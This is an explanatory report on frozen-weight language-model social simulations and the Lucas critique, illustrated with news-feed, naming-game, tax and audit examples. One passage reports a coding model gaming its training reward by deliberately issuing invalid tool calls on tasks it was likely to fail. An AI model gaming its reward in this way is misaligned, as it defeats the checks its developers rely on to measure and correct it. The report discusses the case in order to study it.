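# Frozen-policy language-model simulations and strategic adaptation

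## What a frozen-policy simulation holds fixed

A language-model social simulation uses many copies of a language model to represent people, firms or public bodies that interact over a series of rounds. Researchers use these simulations to study how opinions spread, how sellers set prices, and how a population might respond to a proposed rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two large simulations: AgentSociety, which runs over 10,000 agents in a simulated city, and OASIS, which imitates Twitter and Reddit with up to a million agents.

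In most such programs, the model's weights stay the same from the first round to the last, and only the text given to each agent changes. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to a given text. A program that keeps them fixed is a frozen-policy simulation. "Policy" here has its technical meaning, the mapping from what an agent has seen to a probability for each action. This report calls what a government or platform imposes a "rule" or an "intervention".

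More things change outside the simulation than inside it. Companies retrain their models, developers rewrite instructions, and people adapt to a new rule or find ways around it. According to the Lucas critique in economics, behaviour observed under one rule may not persist under another, because people adjust to the rule. So even if the agents imitate people perfectly on the day a rule takes effect, the forecast could still be wrong a year later.

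### One simulation from start to finish

Suppose a social media platform wants its users to engage with more news and has four possible changes to the feed. It would normally run an A/B test, which shows different versions to different groups of real users. According to *PolicySim* (2026), the drawback is that the platform learns the effects only after real users have experienced them. Trying the changes on simulated users first is cheaper and harms nobody.

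In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then dropped the inactive ones, which left 13,835. Each agent starts with a role prompt describing it as a Twitter user with a given name, username, age, gender and education. At each of 20 steps, the program draws 40 real posts from a fixed pool of about 467,000 and applies the rule for that agent's group. The control group sees the feed unchanged. In one group, news posts replace two random posts, and in another they replace four. A further group gets two news posts in the first and third positions, and the last gets two that appear under a celebrity's name.

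The model reads the whole feed at once and returns its actions, which can be likes, comments, reposts or follows. The program records the actions, adds them and the feed to the agent's memory, deletes memory entries older than five steps, and builds the next feed.

Agents in the control group engaged with news 0.027 times per step. The rate rose to 0.227 with two extra news posts, 0.347 with celebrity names, 0.363 with four extra posts, and 1.618 when news was placed in the top positions. A platform acting on these results would move news to the top.

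Li and colleagues checked the extra-posts conditions against a field experiment with human YouTube users, and the results were close. For each percentage point of news added to the feed, the news share of the agents' engagement rose by 1.33 points with two extra posts and 1.11 with four, while the news share of the humans' viewing rose by 1.36 points. The top-position result has no human comparison, and Li and colleagues advise caution about its size because 70% of the control agents' engagements fell on the first three posts, which may partly reflect how language models process long inputs.

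These checks test whether the agents resemble people at one moment, but leave open what happens afterwards. The pool of posts never changes, and agents can't add to it. On a real platform, once news is ranked at the top, any account that wants an audience has a reason to make its posts look like news, and users who dislike news may learn to scroll past it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback is missing, but argue that the omission affects absolute levels more than differences between conditions, since every condition shares it. That argument holds only if people would adapt to each rule in much the same way, which seems unlikely here because a guaranteed place at the top is worth far more effort to obtain than a random slot among forty.

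Other simulations let agents affect one another. *WhatIf* (2026) lets policymakers steer a crowd of over 12,000 agents through an unfolding hazard. Agents send messages to their social group, and the program calls the model only when something new enters an agent's context. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) describes the general loop. The program decides what each agent can see, then which agents may act. Those agents choose actions, and the program updates their memories, the environment and the network of connections based on those actions before starting again.

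### Four things that can change

The step in which an agent acts is the one that matters most for forecasting. In a slight variation on Li and Tao's notation, the action $a$ at time $t$ is a random draw from a probability distribution:

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid o_t, h_t, c;\ \theta)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes now, $h_t$ is the history in its context, $c$ is its instructions and tools, and $\theta$ is the weights. Li and Tao combine $c$ and $\theta$ into a single "configuration". Keeping them separate is useful because different people change them, and at different speeds.

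| What changes | Who or what changes it | Rough timescale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| History in the context, $h$ | The interaction itself | Rounds |
| Instructions and tools, $c$ | The developer or the user | Days |
| Weights, $\theta$ | The developer, by retraining | Weeks |
| The deployed model (a new $\theta$ altogether) | Whoever chooses the model | Months |

A standard simulation varies only the history.

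A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour because of the examples or events in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had groups of ten agents try to agree on one of ten made-up words over 200 rounds. When the prompts contained no record of past rounds, none of 45 runs ended in agreement. When the prompts showed the last three or ten encounters, all 90 runs reached full agreement at some point, though not all of them kept it. The word "static" in the title of *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) is therefore a little unfair to the simulations the paper criticises. But Chen, Badshah and colleagues are right to distinguish a short loop, in which an agent perceives, acts and receives feedback, from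 the long-term adaptation of the agent itself. They want simulations to include both.

Instructions can change within days. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) of Claude Code, its coding assistant, to make it less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, the line hurt coding quality, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. It was one of three product changes behind six weeks of user complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the underlying weights did not change during that time.

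Retraining means any update to the weights. A developer can do it by fine-tuning, which is further training on example texts, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a reward signal scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to ChatGPT's main model in about a year, each with new training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains on the reactions of live users and can ship new weights as often as every five hours. The interval between updates can therefore range from hours to months, with "weeks" in the middle.

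Replacing one model with another is quick once the replacement exists. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI patched the system prompt on Sunday night, began restoring the earlier version on Monday, and finished about 24 hours later. New models are released over months, and simulations lag behind them. Li and colleagues' news-feed study, published in November 2026, used agents running on a model from 2024.

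How long a frozen forecast stays useful depends on which of these changes comes first and how much it changes behaviour. The adaptation horizon is the time until adaptation makes the forecast wrong.

### Agents reduced to tables

One line of work freezes the policy so completely that no language model runs during the simulation. It uses the naming game, an old model of how conventions arise. Two agents drawn at random from a population each pick a word, and both gain if the words match. There is no reward for agreement across the whole population.

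Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, gave language models a prompt describing this game, with 100 points for a match and a loss of 50 for a mismatch. There were two words to choose from, such as "her" and "his", and the prompt listed up to five past rounds. It did not mention a population. Then, in place of a fresh query in every round, they asked each model once about every memory an agent could possibly have. Each past round leaves one of four combinations (the agent's own word and its partner's), so there are $4^h$ possible memories of length $h$, and

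$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1024 = \frac{4^{6}-1}{3} = 1365$$

memories in all. For each one they read off the scores that the model gave to the two words and converted them into a probability. The agent is now a table of 1,365 probabilities.

The tables reproduce the models well. Flint and colleagues checked the table for Microsoft's Phi-4 with a three-round memory against 1,000 new answers per memory. Four of 64 entries differed at the 5% significance level, about as many as chance would produce.

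With the tables in hand, the behaviour of a very large population follows from one equation. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents whose memory is in state $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting an agent in state $j$. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_{i,j} x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

The first term counts agents leaving state $k$ and the sum counts agents arriving in it. All the $P_k(i,j)$ come from the table, so they are constants. If someone retrained the agents halfway through, or gave them a new prompt, the $P_k(i,j)$ would change and the population could evolve differently.

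Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, reused the tables of four models to run populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, including on networks where each agent meets only its neighbours. They state explicitly in their mathematical treatment that the policies are fixed and that the network does not affect them. In one set of experiments, they planted agents that always use the losing word and measured how many were needed to overturn a settled convention. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median needed was 3% of the population when the planted agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they held the worst-connected positions.

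These thresholds are good evidence of how four particular models respond to pressure through a five-round memory, but weaker evidence of how hard it would be to subvert a deployed system. Its operator might notice the attack and rewrite the instructions, and the attackers could change tactics too.

### Why not solve for the equilibrium?

A game theorist would analyze the naming game by writing down the payoffs and finding the Nash equilibria, without needing to run a simulation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response, meaning that it earns the agent the most, given what the others do.

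This runs into difficulty early with language-model agents. Li and colleagues' simulated Twitter users have no payoffs and are prompted to engage with whatever they find relevant, so a theorist has nothing to maximise. Even when the prompt specifies a score, the model's decision process is opaque and may not maximise it, which is why Flint and colleagues had to measure their 1,365 probabilities.

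Many games also have several equilibria. In the naming game, everyone saying "her" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone saying "his", so we can't predict from the payoffs which one a population will reach. In simulation, populations built from Qwen and Phi-4 converged on "her" and those built from GPT-4o and Llama on "his", although single agents of the four models started with nearly identical leanings.

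Open-ended language is a further obstacle, since nobody can list every offer, threat or joke that an agent might write. Some designers restrict agents to a menu of actions with explicit consequences. Li and Tao warn that if the designer's rules determine most of what happens, the language model may end up only narrating dynamics that the designer wrote in advance.

Agents in a frozen simulation have not adjusted to one another, as agents in an equilibrium analysis have. Using Llama's tables for the words "young" and "old", Passaro and colleagues found that populations of 1,000 or more in which any agent could meet any other never settled on one word, in runs of up to 100,000 rounds. Yet unless the two words were exactly equally common, an agent could have earned more by always using the more common one. The disagreement lasts because no agent can change its table. Behaviour also stays the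 same in a Nash equilibrium, but only because no agent would gain from a change.

The prisoner's dilemma makes it easy to calculate the error that comes from confusing these two kinds of stability. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Defecting is the best response to whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would be better off cooperating. Two frozen agents that each cooperate 90% of the time, whatever happens, average 2.89 points a round for as long as the researcher runs the program. If one of them could learn, it would do best to defect every time, for an average of 4.6. If the other then learned as well, both would defect and get 1 point a round.

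Many real interactions are repeated games, in which the same players meet again and can respond to what happened before. The prospect of retaliation can then make cooperation a best response, and the number of equilibria grows. Equilibrium analysis describes where adjustment could stop, but not how long adjustment takes or whether agents that all learn at once ever reach that point.

Cursor's coding model, a deployed product, made such an adjustment during training. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded any training example in which the model issued an invalid tool call (a malformed command to another program), so an invalid call was never penalized. The model learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. They then changed the rule to count invalid calls as failures. If they had first tested the original rule on a copy of the model with frozen weights, the copy could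 not have learned to avoid penalties this way.

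## The Lucas critique and how far it applies to language-model agents

Cursor's model changed its behaviour in response to the rule that scored it. Macroeconomists had the same problem with whole countries in the 1970s. Unemployment had tended to be low in years of high inflation, a relationship called the Phillips curve. The large statistical models that governments consulted had this relationship built in, and their simulations implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such simulations give no useful information about what would happen under a different rule, however well the models fit the past.

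### How a stable correlation disappears

Lucas's explanation starts with a seller who can see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. If that price goes up by 4%, perhaps customers want more of this product, and then it pays to produce more. Or perhaps all prices have gone up, and then it doesn't. The seller has to guess, and the best guess divides the surprise between the two causes. Averaged over many sellers, output is

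$$y_t = \bar{y}_t + s\beta\,(p_t - p^e_t), \qquad s = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\bar{y}_t$ is normal output, $p_t$ is the general price level, $p^e_t$ is the level that sellers expected (all in logarithms), and $\beta$ is how strongly sellers respond to a better price for their own product. The fraction $s$ is the part of a surprise that sellers put down to their own market. It depends on $\tau^2$, which measures how much prices vary from one market to another, and on $\sigma^2$, which measures how unpredictable the general level is.

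Suppose $s\beta$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for a long time, with random ups and downs. Sellers expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and in a year with 0% it is 1% below. A statistician who plots output against inflation finds a stable line, and more years of data fit the same line. The government then sets inflation at 4% every year to get 1% more output. Sellers come to expect 4%, so output goes back to normal while inflation stays at 4%. The statistician estimated the old relationship correctly, but it depended on sellers' expectations, which depended on the government's rule.

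The slope can change too. If the government's attempts to steer demand make the general price level less predictable, $\sigma^2$ rises and sellers attribute less of each surprise to their own market. When $\sigma^2$ equals $\tau^2$, $s$ is one half. If $\sigma^2$ then triples, $s$ falls to a quarter, and a given surprise raises output by half as much. Only $\beta$, which reflects tastes and technology, has a good chance of staying the same when the rule changes.

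Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. The credit lets firms subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes, and the standard forecasting method of the time treated any such credit as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a reason to buy now. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that a credit that governments offer often but always withdraw quickly would have about seven times the effect of a permanent credit of the same size. For a credit that is on for one year and off for five, on average, the ratio was about 4.5, though he thought more realistic delays would reduce it somewhat. A language-model agent whose prompt gives today's tax credit but not its duration has to assume a duration, and its answer could be off by a similar factor.

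Lucas accepted that short-term forecasts worked well under an unchanged rule, since forecasters kept adjusting their equations to recent errors. He objected to treating that success as evidence about a new rule. He also rejected the defence that people adapt slowly enough for a forecast to hold for a few quarters, because an openly temporary tax surcharge immediately changes how much people spend out of their remaining income. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) defends forecasts of modest interventions with other economists' argument that the public may take a long time to notice a small enough change. For Lucas, predicting people's response depends on whether they understand the rule. If the government announces it and people believe it, an outsider who knows what they want has some hope of working out what they will do. But when the government changes course without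 explanation, people find out gradually and unevenly, and nobody can predict how their behaviour will change over time.

The historical record supports the critique but shows no single speed of adaptation. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith estimated wage equations for the United Kingdom from 1857 to 1987 and for the United States from 1892 to 1987. The coefficients shifted substantially when the behaviour of inflation changed, above all when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system broke down in the late 1960s. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard studied a much shorter period, after the US Federal Reserve changed course in October 1979. He found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial effect on the gap between short-term and long-term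 interest rates. Bond traders apparently adapted when the people who set wages and prices had hardly begun to, so one intervention can have several adaptation horizons.

### What stays fixed when the rule changes

Economists responded by building models out of "deep parameters", such as preferences and technology, which they expect to stay the same under any rule. The standard type is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives the behaviour of an economy from what its households and firms want and can produce. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, compares these with neural networks that learn from recorded examples to predict the next state of an environment, and restates the Lucas critique as a proposition about the two. In slightly changed notation, the economy moves according to

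$$x_{t+1} = G\big(x_t,\; r_\psi(x_t),\; \varepsilon_{t+1};\; d\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the economy, $r_\psi(x_t)$ is what the government does in that state under rule $\psi$, $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ is a random shock and $d$ stands for the deep parameters. The crucial assumption is that $d$ does not depend on $\psi$. Anyone who knows $G$ can then predict what happens under a new rule $\psi'$ by putting $r_{\psi'}$ in place of $r_\psi$. A network trained on data from one rule has learned $G$ and $r_\psi$ fused together. Under the new rule it goes on predicting as if the old one applied, and its error is the difference between $G$ with $r_{\psi'}$ and $G$ with $r_\psi$.

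Xu adds that swapping in the new rule is exact only for quantities that past decisions have already settled, such as the existing stock of machines. This matters a great deal for social simulation because prices, hiring and anything else that depends on expectations will respond to the whole future course of the rule, so $G$ itself shifts. Predicting those requires working out again what people would decide under the new rule, and more data from the old rule won't help.

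A fitted model's error under a new rule depends on whether the rule moves the economy into states that the training data didn't cover. Xu trained several kinds of network, including transformers (the architecture behind language models), on simulated economies under one rule and tested them under another, measuring errors in standard deviations of the training data. Under the original rule, every error was below 0.1. When the government in one economy made its spending higher and more persistent, the transformer's error rose to 2.9. When the central bank in another economy reacted twice as strongly to inflation, the error was only about 0.2, because the stricter rule kept the economy within a narrower range of states that the training data already covered. Three further changes (more generous unemployment benefits, a carbon tax and cheaper market entry for firms) all moved the economy to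 new states, and errors ranged from 3.3 to 18.9.

Training on data from many rules reduced the transformer's error in the spending example from 2.9 to 0.3, but the test rule lay within the range of the training rules. When a rule is familiar, language models probably resemble the transformer trained on many rules, because their training text describes many taxes, fines and price controls and how people responded to them. When a rule is unlike any that people have written about, language models may be closer to the transformer trained without that variety.

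### An audit rule that seems to do nothing

Suppose a regulator requires AI developers to run certain safety tests before each release. Skipping the tests saves a developer 2 million dollars. The regulator audits each release with probability $q$ and fines violators 10 million dollars. The expected net gain from skipping the tests is $2 - 10q$ million dollars, so a developer who cares only about money will skip them if $q$ is below 0.2.

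A researcher builds frozen agents that imitate how developers behaved before the rule, and they violate 10% of the time whatever $q$ is. Real developers adjust. Let $p_t$ be their violation rate in cycle $t$, and suppose that the log-odds of a violation move each cycle by 0.5 times the net gain:

$$\ln\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + 0.5\,(2 - 10q)$$

The violation rate starts at 10%, which corresponds to log-odds of $-2.20$. With $q = 0.1$, the net gain is 1 and the log-odds rise by 0.5 a cycle, so the violation rate passes 50% after about 4.4 cycles and 90% after about 8.8. With $q = 0.25$, the net gain is $-0.5$ and the log-odds fall by 0.25 a cycle, so the violation rate falls to 1% after about 9.6 cycles.

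| Violation rate | Start | After 2 cycles | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen agents, any $q$ | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Adaptive developers, $q = 0.1$ | 10% | 23% | 58% | 94% |
| Adaptive developers, $q = 0.19$ | 10% | 11% | 12% | 15% |
| Adaptive developers, $q = 0.25$ | 10% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

The frozen simulation predicts outcomes that are too good under weak enforcement and too bad under strong enforcement. Anyone who used it to compare the two would conclude that audits do nothing and might well cut them to save money. Li and colleagues defended their news-feed experiment by arguing that missing feedback affects absolute levels more than differences between conditions. Here the missing feedback accounts for the entire difference between weak and strong enforcement, which is 93 percentage points after ten cycles with feedback and zero in the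 frozen simulation.

The example also gives the adaptation horizon a precise meaning. Someone has to decide how large an error the forecast can have before it stops being useful. If $p_0$ is the forecast and $p^*$ is the rate at which the error becomes unacceptable, the horizon is

$$T = \frac{\left|\,\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\right|}{0.5\,\left|2 - 10q\right|}$$

If a regulator can tolerate an error of a factor of two, the forecast lasts 1.6 cycles at $q = 0.1$, by which time violations have risen to 20%, and 3 cycles at $q = 0.25$, by which time they have fallen to 5%. It lasts 16 cycles at $q = 0.19$, because violating earns developers so little that they hardly change their behavior. At exactly $q = 0.2$ they have no reason to change, so the forecast lasts indefinitely.

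The speed of 0.5 is made up, and doubling it would halve all the times above. The length of a cycle matters just as much. 4.4 cycles take a little over a year if developers adjust once a quarter, but less than a day if an automatic training process adjusts every five hours, as Cursor's could.

### Can a model reason its way around the problem?

The frozen agents in this example are unusually poor at reasoning. A current language model told of a 10% chance of a fine of 10 can work out that the expected fine is 1. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) reply to the Lucas critique along these lines in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. They argue that a language model is less exposed to the critique than older simulated agents, which follow rules a programmer wrote in advance, because it can reason about a change in its environment.

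I think this reply is right as far as it goes.

An agent with fixed weights can still respond to a new rule stated in its prompt, behaving one way under a 10% audit rate and another under 25%. The researcher also knows exactly what each agent has been told, which suits Lucas's case of an announced and well-understood rule. But the mapping from prompt to action does not change, so the simulation is reliable for an untried rule only if that mapping is already right for it.

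Horton and colleagues' closest test is a hiring experiment. They asked 43 models to choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job, one with a year's experience and one with none. A $15 minimum wage, applied in half of the scenarios, raised the hourly pay of the person hired by $1.31 and shifted hiring slightly towards the experienced applicant, the same direction that Horton had found in a field experiment with human employers. But the prompt never mentioned a minimum wage. The program raised any request below $15 to $15, so the models were responding to higher wages and had no new rule to reason about. They also could not respond by hiring no one.

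The result also depended on an expectation about wages. When the prompt included a typical wage of $12, the effect on pay grew to $1.98 and the effect on experience rose from about one month to three. Horton and colleagues suggest that without this figure the models fill in a typical wage of their own, and that human subjects would plausibly do the same. The forecast in Lucas's tax credit example had the same weakness, because it depended on an unstated belief.

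*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests a separate question, whether models can predict a policy's effects at all, using 40 published evaluations of real policies. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were right 79.6% of the time overall but had critical failures where counterfactual reasoning matters most. A simulation would be most valuable for policies whose effects are the opposite of what most people expect. Newer models may well score higher.

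Better reasoning could even make a forecast less accurate for a while. In the audit example with $q = 0.1$, an agent that calculates perfectly violates every time from the first cycle, while the developers take 4.4 cycles to reach a 50% violation rate. For the first 4.8 cycles, an agent that reasons poorly and stays at 10% is closer to the developers' actual rate than the agent that calculates perfectly. Reasoning can find where adaptation ends up, but the researcher needs another source for how long it takes.

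### Letting the agents vote on the rule

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy of up to 100 workers who choose how many hours to work and a planner who sets their income tax rates. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays all the parts. In one version, the workers vote at the end of each tax year on whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. Karten and colleagues claim that these votes mitigate the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy.

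This reverses the critique, which concerns how people change their behaviour when the rules change. Voting gives the workers a way to influence the rules. It is worth simulating because real governments do lose elections, but it doesn't make the workers' response to any given tax more accurate, and may make that response harder to get right. In the 100-worker run, the planner changed almost every year. A real worker who expected that would consider next year's taxes when deciding whether to train for a better job or take income early. The simulated workers have fixed skills and choose only their current hours, so they have no reason to plan ahead.

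A different part of the system does address the critique. The usual formula for optimal taxes assumes a fixed response of earnings to tax rates, but Karten and colleagues point out that this response changes when the rates do. Their workers get about 120 steps to adapt to each tax schedule before the planner sets the next one, so the planner sees their response to the schedule in force. The workers adapt entirely through their prompts, which contain the history and some guidance on the direction in which to adjust their hours. The weights, the general form of the instructions and the choice of model never change. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) describes this as a general limit of economic simulations with language models, in which agents revise their plans within a run but the model is a fixed asset and the agents acquire no lasting skills or tools.

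### Pandemic fatigue in a prompt

In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) simulated all 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. Asking a language model about each resident would have been far too expensive, so they grouped residents into "archetypes" by age band, income band and other traits. For each archetype, they asked GPT-3.5 several times whether such a person would stay at home or go to work, turned the answers into a probability, and drew each resident's decision from it. The prompt included the number of new cases nearby, the months since the pandemic began and any stimulus payment.

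The method forecast better than hand-written behavioural rules, with a mean squared error of 25 against 41 for unemployment and 95 against 2,915 for infections. Chopra and colleagues present it as a way to deal with the Lucas critique because the agents' behaviour adapts as the epidemic unfolds. But Lucas did not accept good forecasts under the policy rules of the time as evidence about what would happen under other rules.

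Their two counterfactual experiments don't change a policy rule either. In one, they told the agents that 30 more weeks had passed since the start of the pandemic. The agents became less willing to isolate, and the outbreak grew. In the other, they made the virus about as contagious as the Omicron variant. Both experiments are reasonable ways to study an epidemic, but a test of the Lucas critique would need a policy change, such as a new benefit rule or a different lockdown.

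The "fatigue" in the first experiment is also a narrow sort of adaptation. The simulated residents isolated less because the length of the pandemic given in the prompt increased, not because they grew tired of staying at home. GPT-3.5 already associated a longer pandemic with less isolation, quite possibly from text written during the real one, and Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the model may know things from after the simulated period. The history channel therefore carries a few summary figures, while the weights, the instructions and two coefficients stay fixed. The coefficients convert willingness to work and past unemployment claims into an unemployment rate. Chopra and colleagues fitted them to a few months of data that overlapped with a round of stimulus payments, and a different payment scheme could change the relationships they describe, just as policy changes shifted the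 slopes in Lucas's examples.

### Can a model's dispositions count as deep parameters?

All of these simulations rely on fixed weights to turn new text into the right new behaviour. For this to work, the dispositions in the weights must serve as Lucas's $\beta$ and stay the same under every rule. They do stay the same within a simulation, because the program never updates the weights. But they must also match something equally stable in the people or AI systems that the simulation represents, which is a harder requirement to meet.

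A model's default dispositions are a poor stand-in for stable human preferences. Horton and colleagues had four models divide money between themselves and another player. Without further instructions, Llama-3-70B was fairly selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek leaned towards the largest total payoff, and none of them matched the human subjects well. Another experiment measured status quo bias, which should strongly affect how agents react to a new rule. Presenting an option as the status quo raised the log-odds of choosing it by 0.93 in GPT-4 and by 0.32 in GPT-4o, two models from the same developer, and at most one of these estimates can be right for people if human preferences are stable.

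Preferences that the researcher writes into the prompt do better. When told to care only about their own payoff, only about the total, or only about fairness, the models almost always followed the instruction. Horton and colleagues then chose the mix of these types that best reproduced human choices in simple games and tested the same mix on more complicated ones. The mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without such instructions. This is similar to how economists use deep parameters, because the researcher specifies each preference and its share of the population, then uses the model to predict behavior in a new situation. But the test only covered new two-player games, and didn't measure how people adapt after a rule changes.

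*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that instructing a model to be more risk-averse also activates unrelated concepts that can distort its economic reasoning. Strengthening the features inside the network that represent risk aversion produced a smoother shift between shares and government bonds. With either method, the researcher can adjust how risk-averse the model is, but can determine the right level only by comparison with human data.

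The case for treating dispositions as deep parameters is even weaker in simulations of deployed AI systems. A model's dispositions come partly from training rewards, which a developer chooses with its own costs and penalties in mind. If the regulator in the audit example raised the fine, a developer could retrain its agents to be more careful. The weights would then be a fitted decision rule in Xu's sense, and the deep parameters would be what the developer gains by cutting corners and how much it cares about money. Between updates, however, a deployed model's weights are constant, so a simulation that runs the same version has exactly the right weights until the developer releases a new version.

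## In-context learning as adaptation without retraining

An agent with fixed weights can still respond to how its opponents have played, because its prompt contains the history of play. One popular account treats this history as evidence about what kind of opponent the model faces, and the weights as the rule for drawing conclusions from it. If this is right, agents in a frozen-policy simulation can do a lot of strategic learning, possibly enough to reach a Nash equilibrium without retraining.

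### An update between two opponents

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one player defects). The agent thinks its opponent is one of two types. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The other type always defects. Both types slip 10% of the time and do the opposite of what their rule prescribes. The agent starts with even odds, and Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by how much better one type explains each move:

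$$\frac{P(\text{tit-for-tat}\mid h)}{P(\text{defector}\mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{tit-for-tat})}{P(\text{defector})}\;\prod_{s}\frac{P(a_s\mid \text{tit-for-tat},\,h_s)}{P(a_s\mid \text{defector},\,h_s)}$$

Here $a_s$ is the opponent's move in round $s$ and $h_s$ is the history before it. While the agent cooperates, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability 0.9 and a defector with probability 0.1, so a cooperative move is nine times as likely from a tit-for-tat player and a defection is nine times as likely from a defector.

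| Opponent's moves so far | Odds of tit-for-tat | Probability of tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| C | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| C, C | 81 to 1 | 99% |
| C, C, D | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| C, C, D, D | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| C, C, D, D, D | 1 to 9 | 10% |

In a long game, an agent that always cooperates averages 2.7 points a round against tit-for-tat and 0.3 against a defector. An agent that always defects averages 1.4 against either. Cooperating is therefore the better of these two plans when the probability that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat is above 46%, so the agent should keep cooperating after the first two defections and stop after the third.

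The agent's own moves affect what it can learn. Suppose a tit-for-tat opponent defects by mistake in each of the first two rounds. The agent cooperates in the first round, but the probability it assigns to tit-for-tat then falls to 10%, and to about 1% after the second round, so it defects from the second round on. From the third round, both possible opponent strategies call for defection, so the history no longer distinguishes them and the agent never discovers its mistake. A sufficiently patient agent would cooperate for a couple of rounds to find out which type it faces, losing an average of 1.1 points a round if the opponent is a defector.

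The update also assumes that the opponent never changes type. If a tit-for-tat opponent cooperates for 20 rounds and its developer then retrains it to always defect, the odds still favor tit-for-tat by $9^{20}$ to 1. It takes 20 defections in a row to bring the odds back to even, and the agent earns nothing in those rounds. An agent that remembered only the last five rounds would stop cooperating after three defections.

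### Do language models update this way?

Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain why training on text might produce something similar. A document usually keeps to one subject, so a model predicts the next word better if it works out what that subject is. It can work out what the examples in a prompt have in common in the same way. Xie and Liang proved that this happens, under certain conditions, for artificial text generated by a mixture of simple random processes with hidden states. Small networks trained on such text did learn from examples in their prompts. On this account, a model given the transcript of a repeated game can infer the opponent's strategy as it would infer the subject of a document.

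In-context adaptation need not be slow when there are many possible strategies. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a theoretical bound of $\log(N)/\tau$ on the error, where $N$ is the number of components in the mixture that generates the data and $\tau$ is the length of the context. For the same context length, going from eight components to a million raises the bound less than sevenfold. The bound requires the true process to be in the mixture.

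Actual language models fit the Bayesian account only loosely. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner forecasts a 70% chance of heads and then sees a toss drawn from that forecast, its next forecast should still be 70% on average. The models violated this property, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data the way Bayesian learning requires, so Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The order of moves in a repeated game does matter, so the test doesn't apply there directly, but the results are still a reason to measure how a model updates before relying on a theorem about Bayesian agents.

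### Regret

Regret measures learning without any assumption about what the agent believes. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent picks a probability $\pi_t(a)$ for each action $a$, and then finds out the loss $\ell_t(a)$ that each action would have brought. Its regret is its total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a}\pi_t(a)\,\ell_t(a)\;-\;\min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a)$$

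If an agent loses 120 points over 50 rounds and the best fixed action would have lost 100, its regret is 20, or 0.4 a round. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round goes to zero. When every player in a repeated game has sublinear regret, their play over time approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium.

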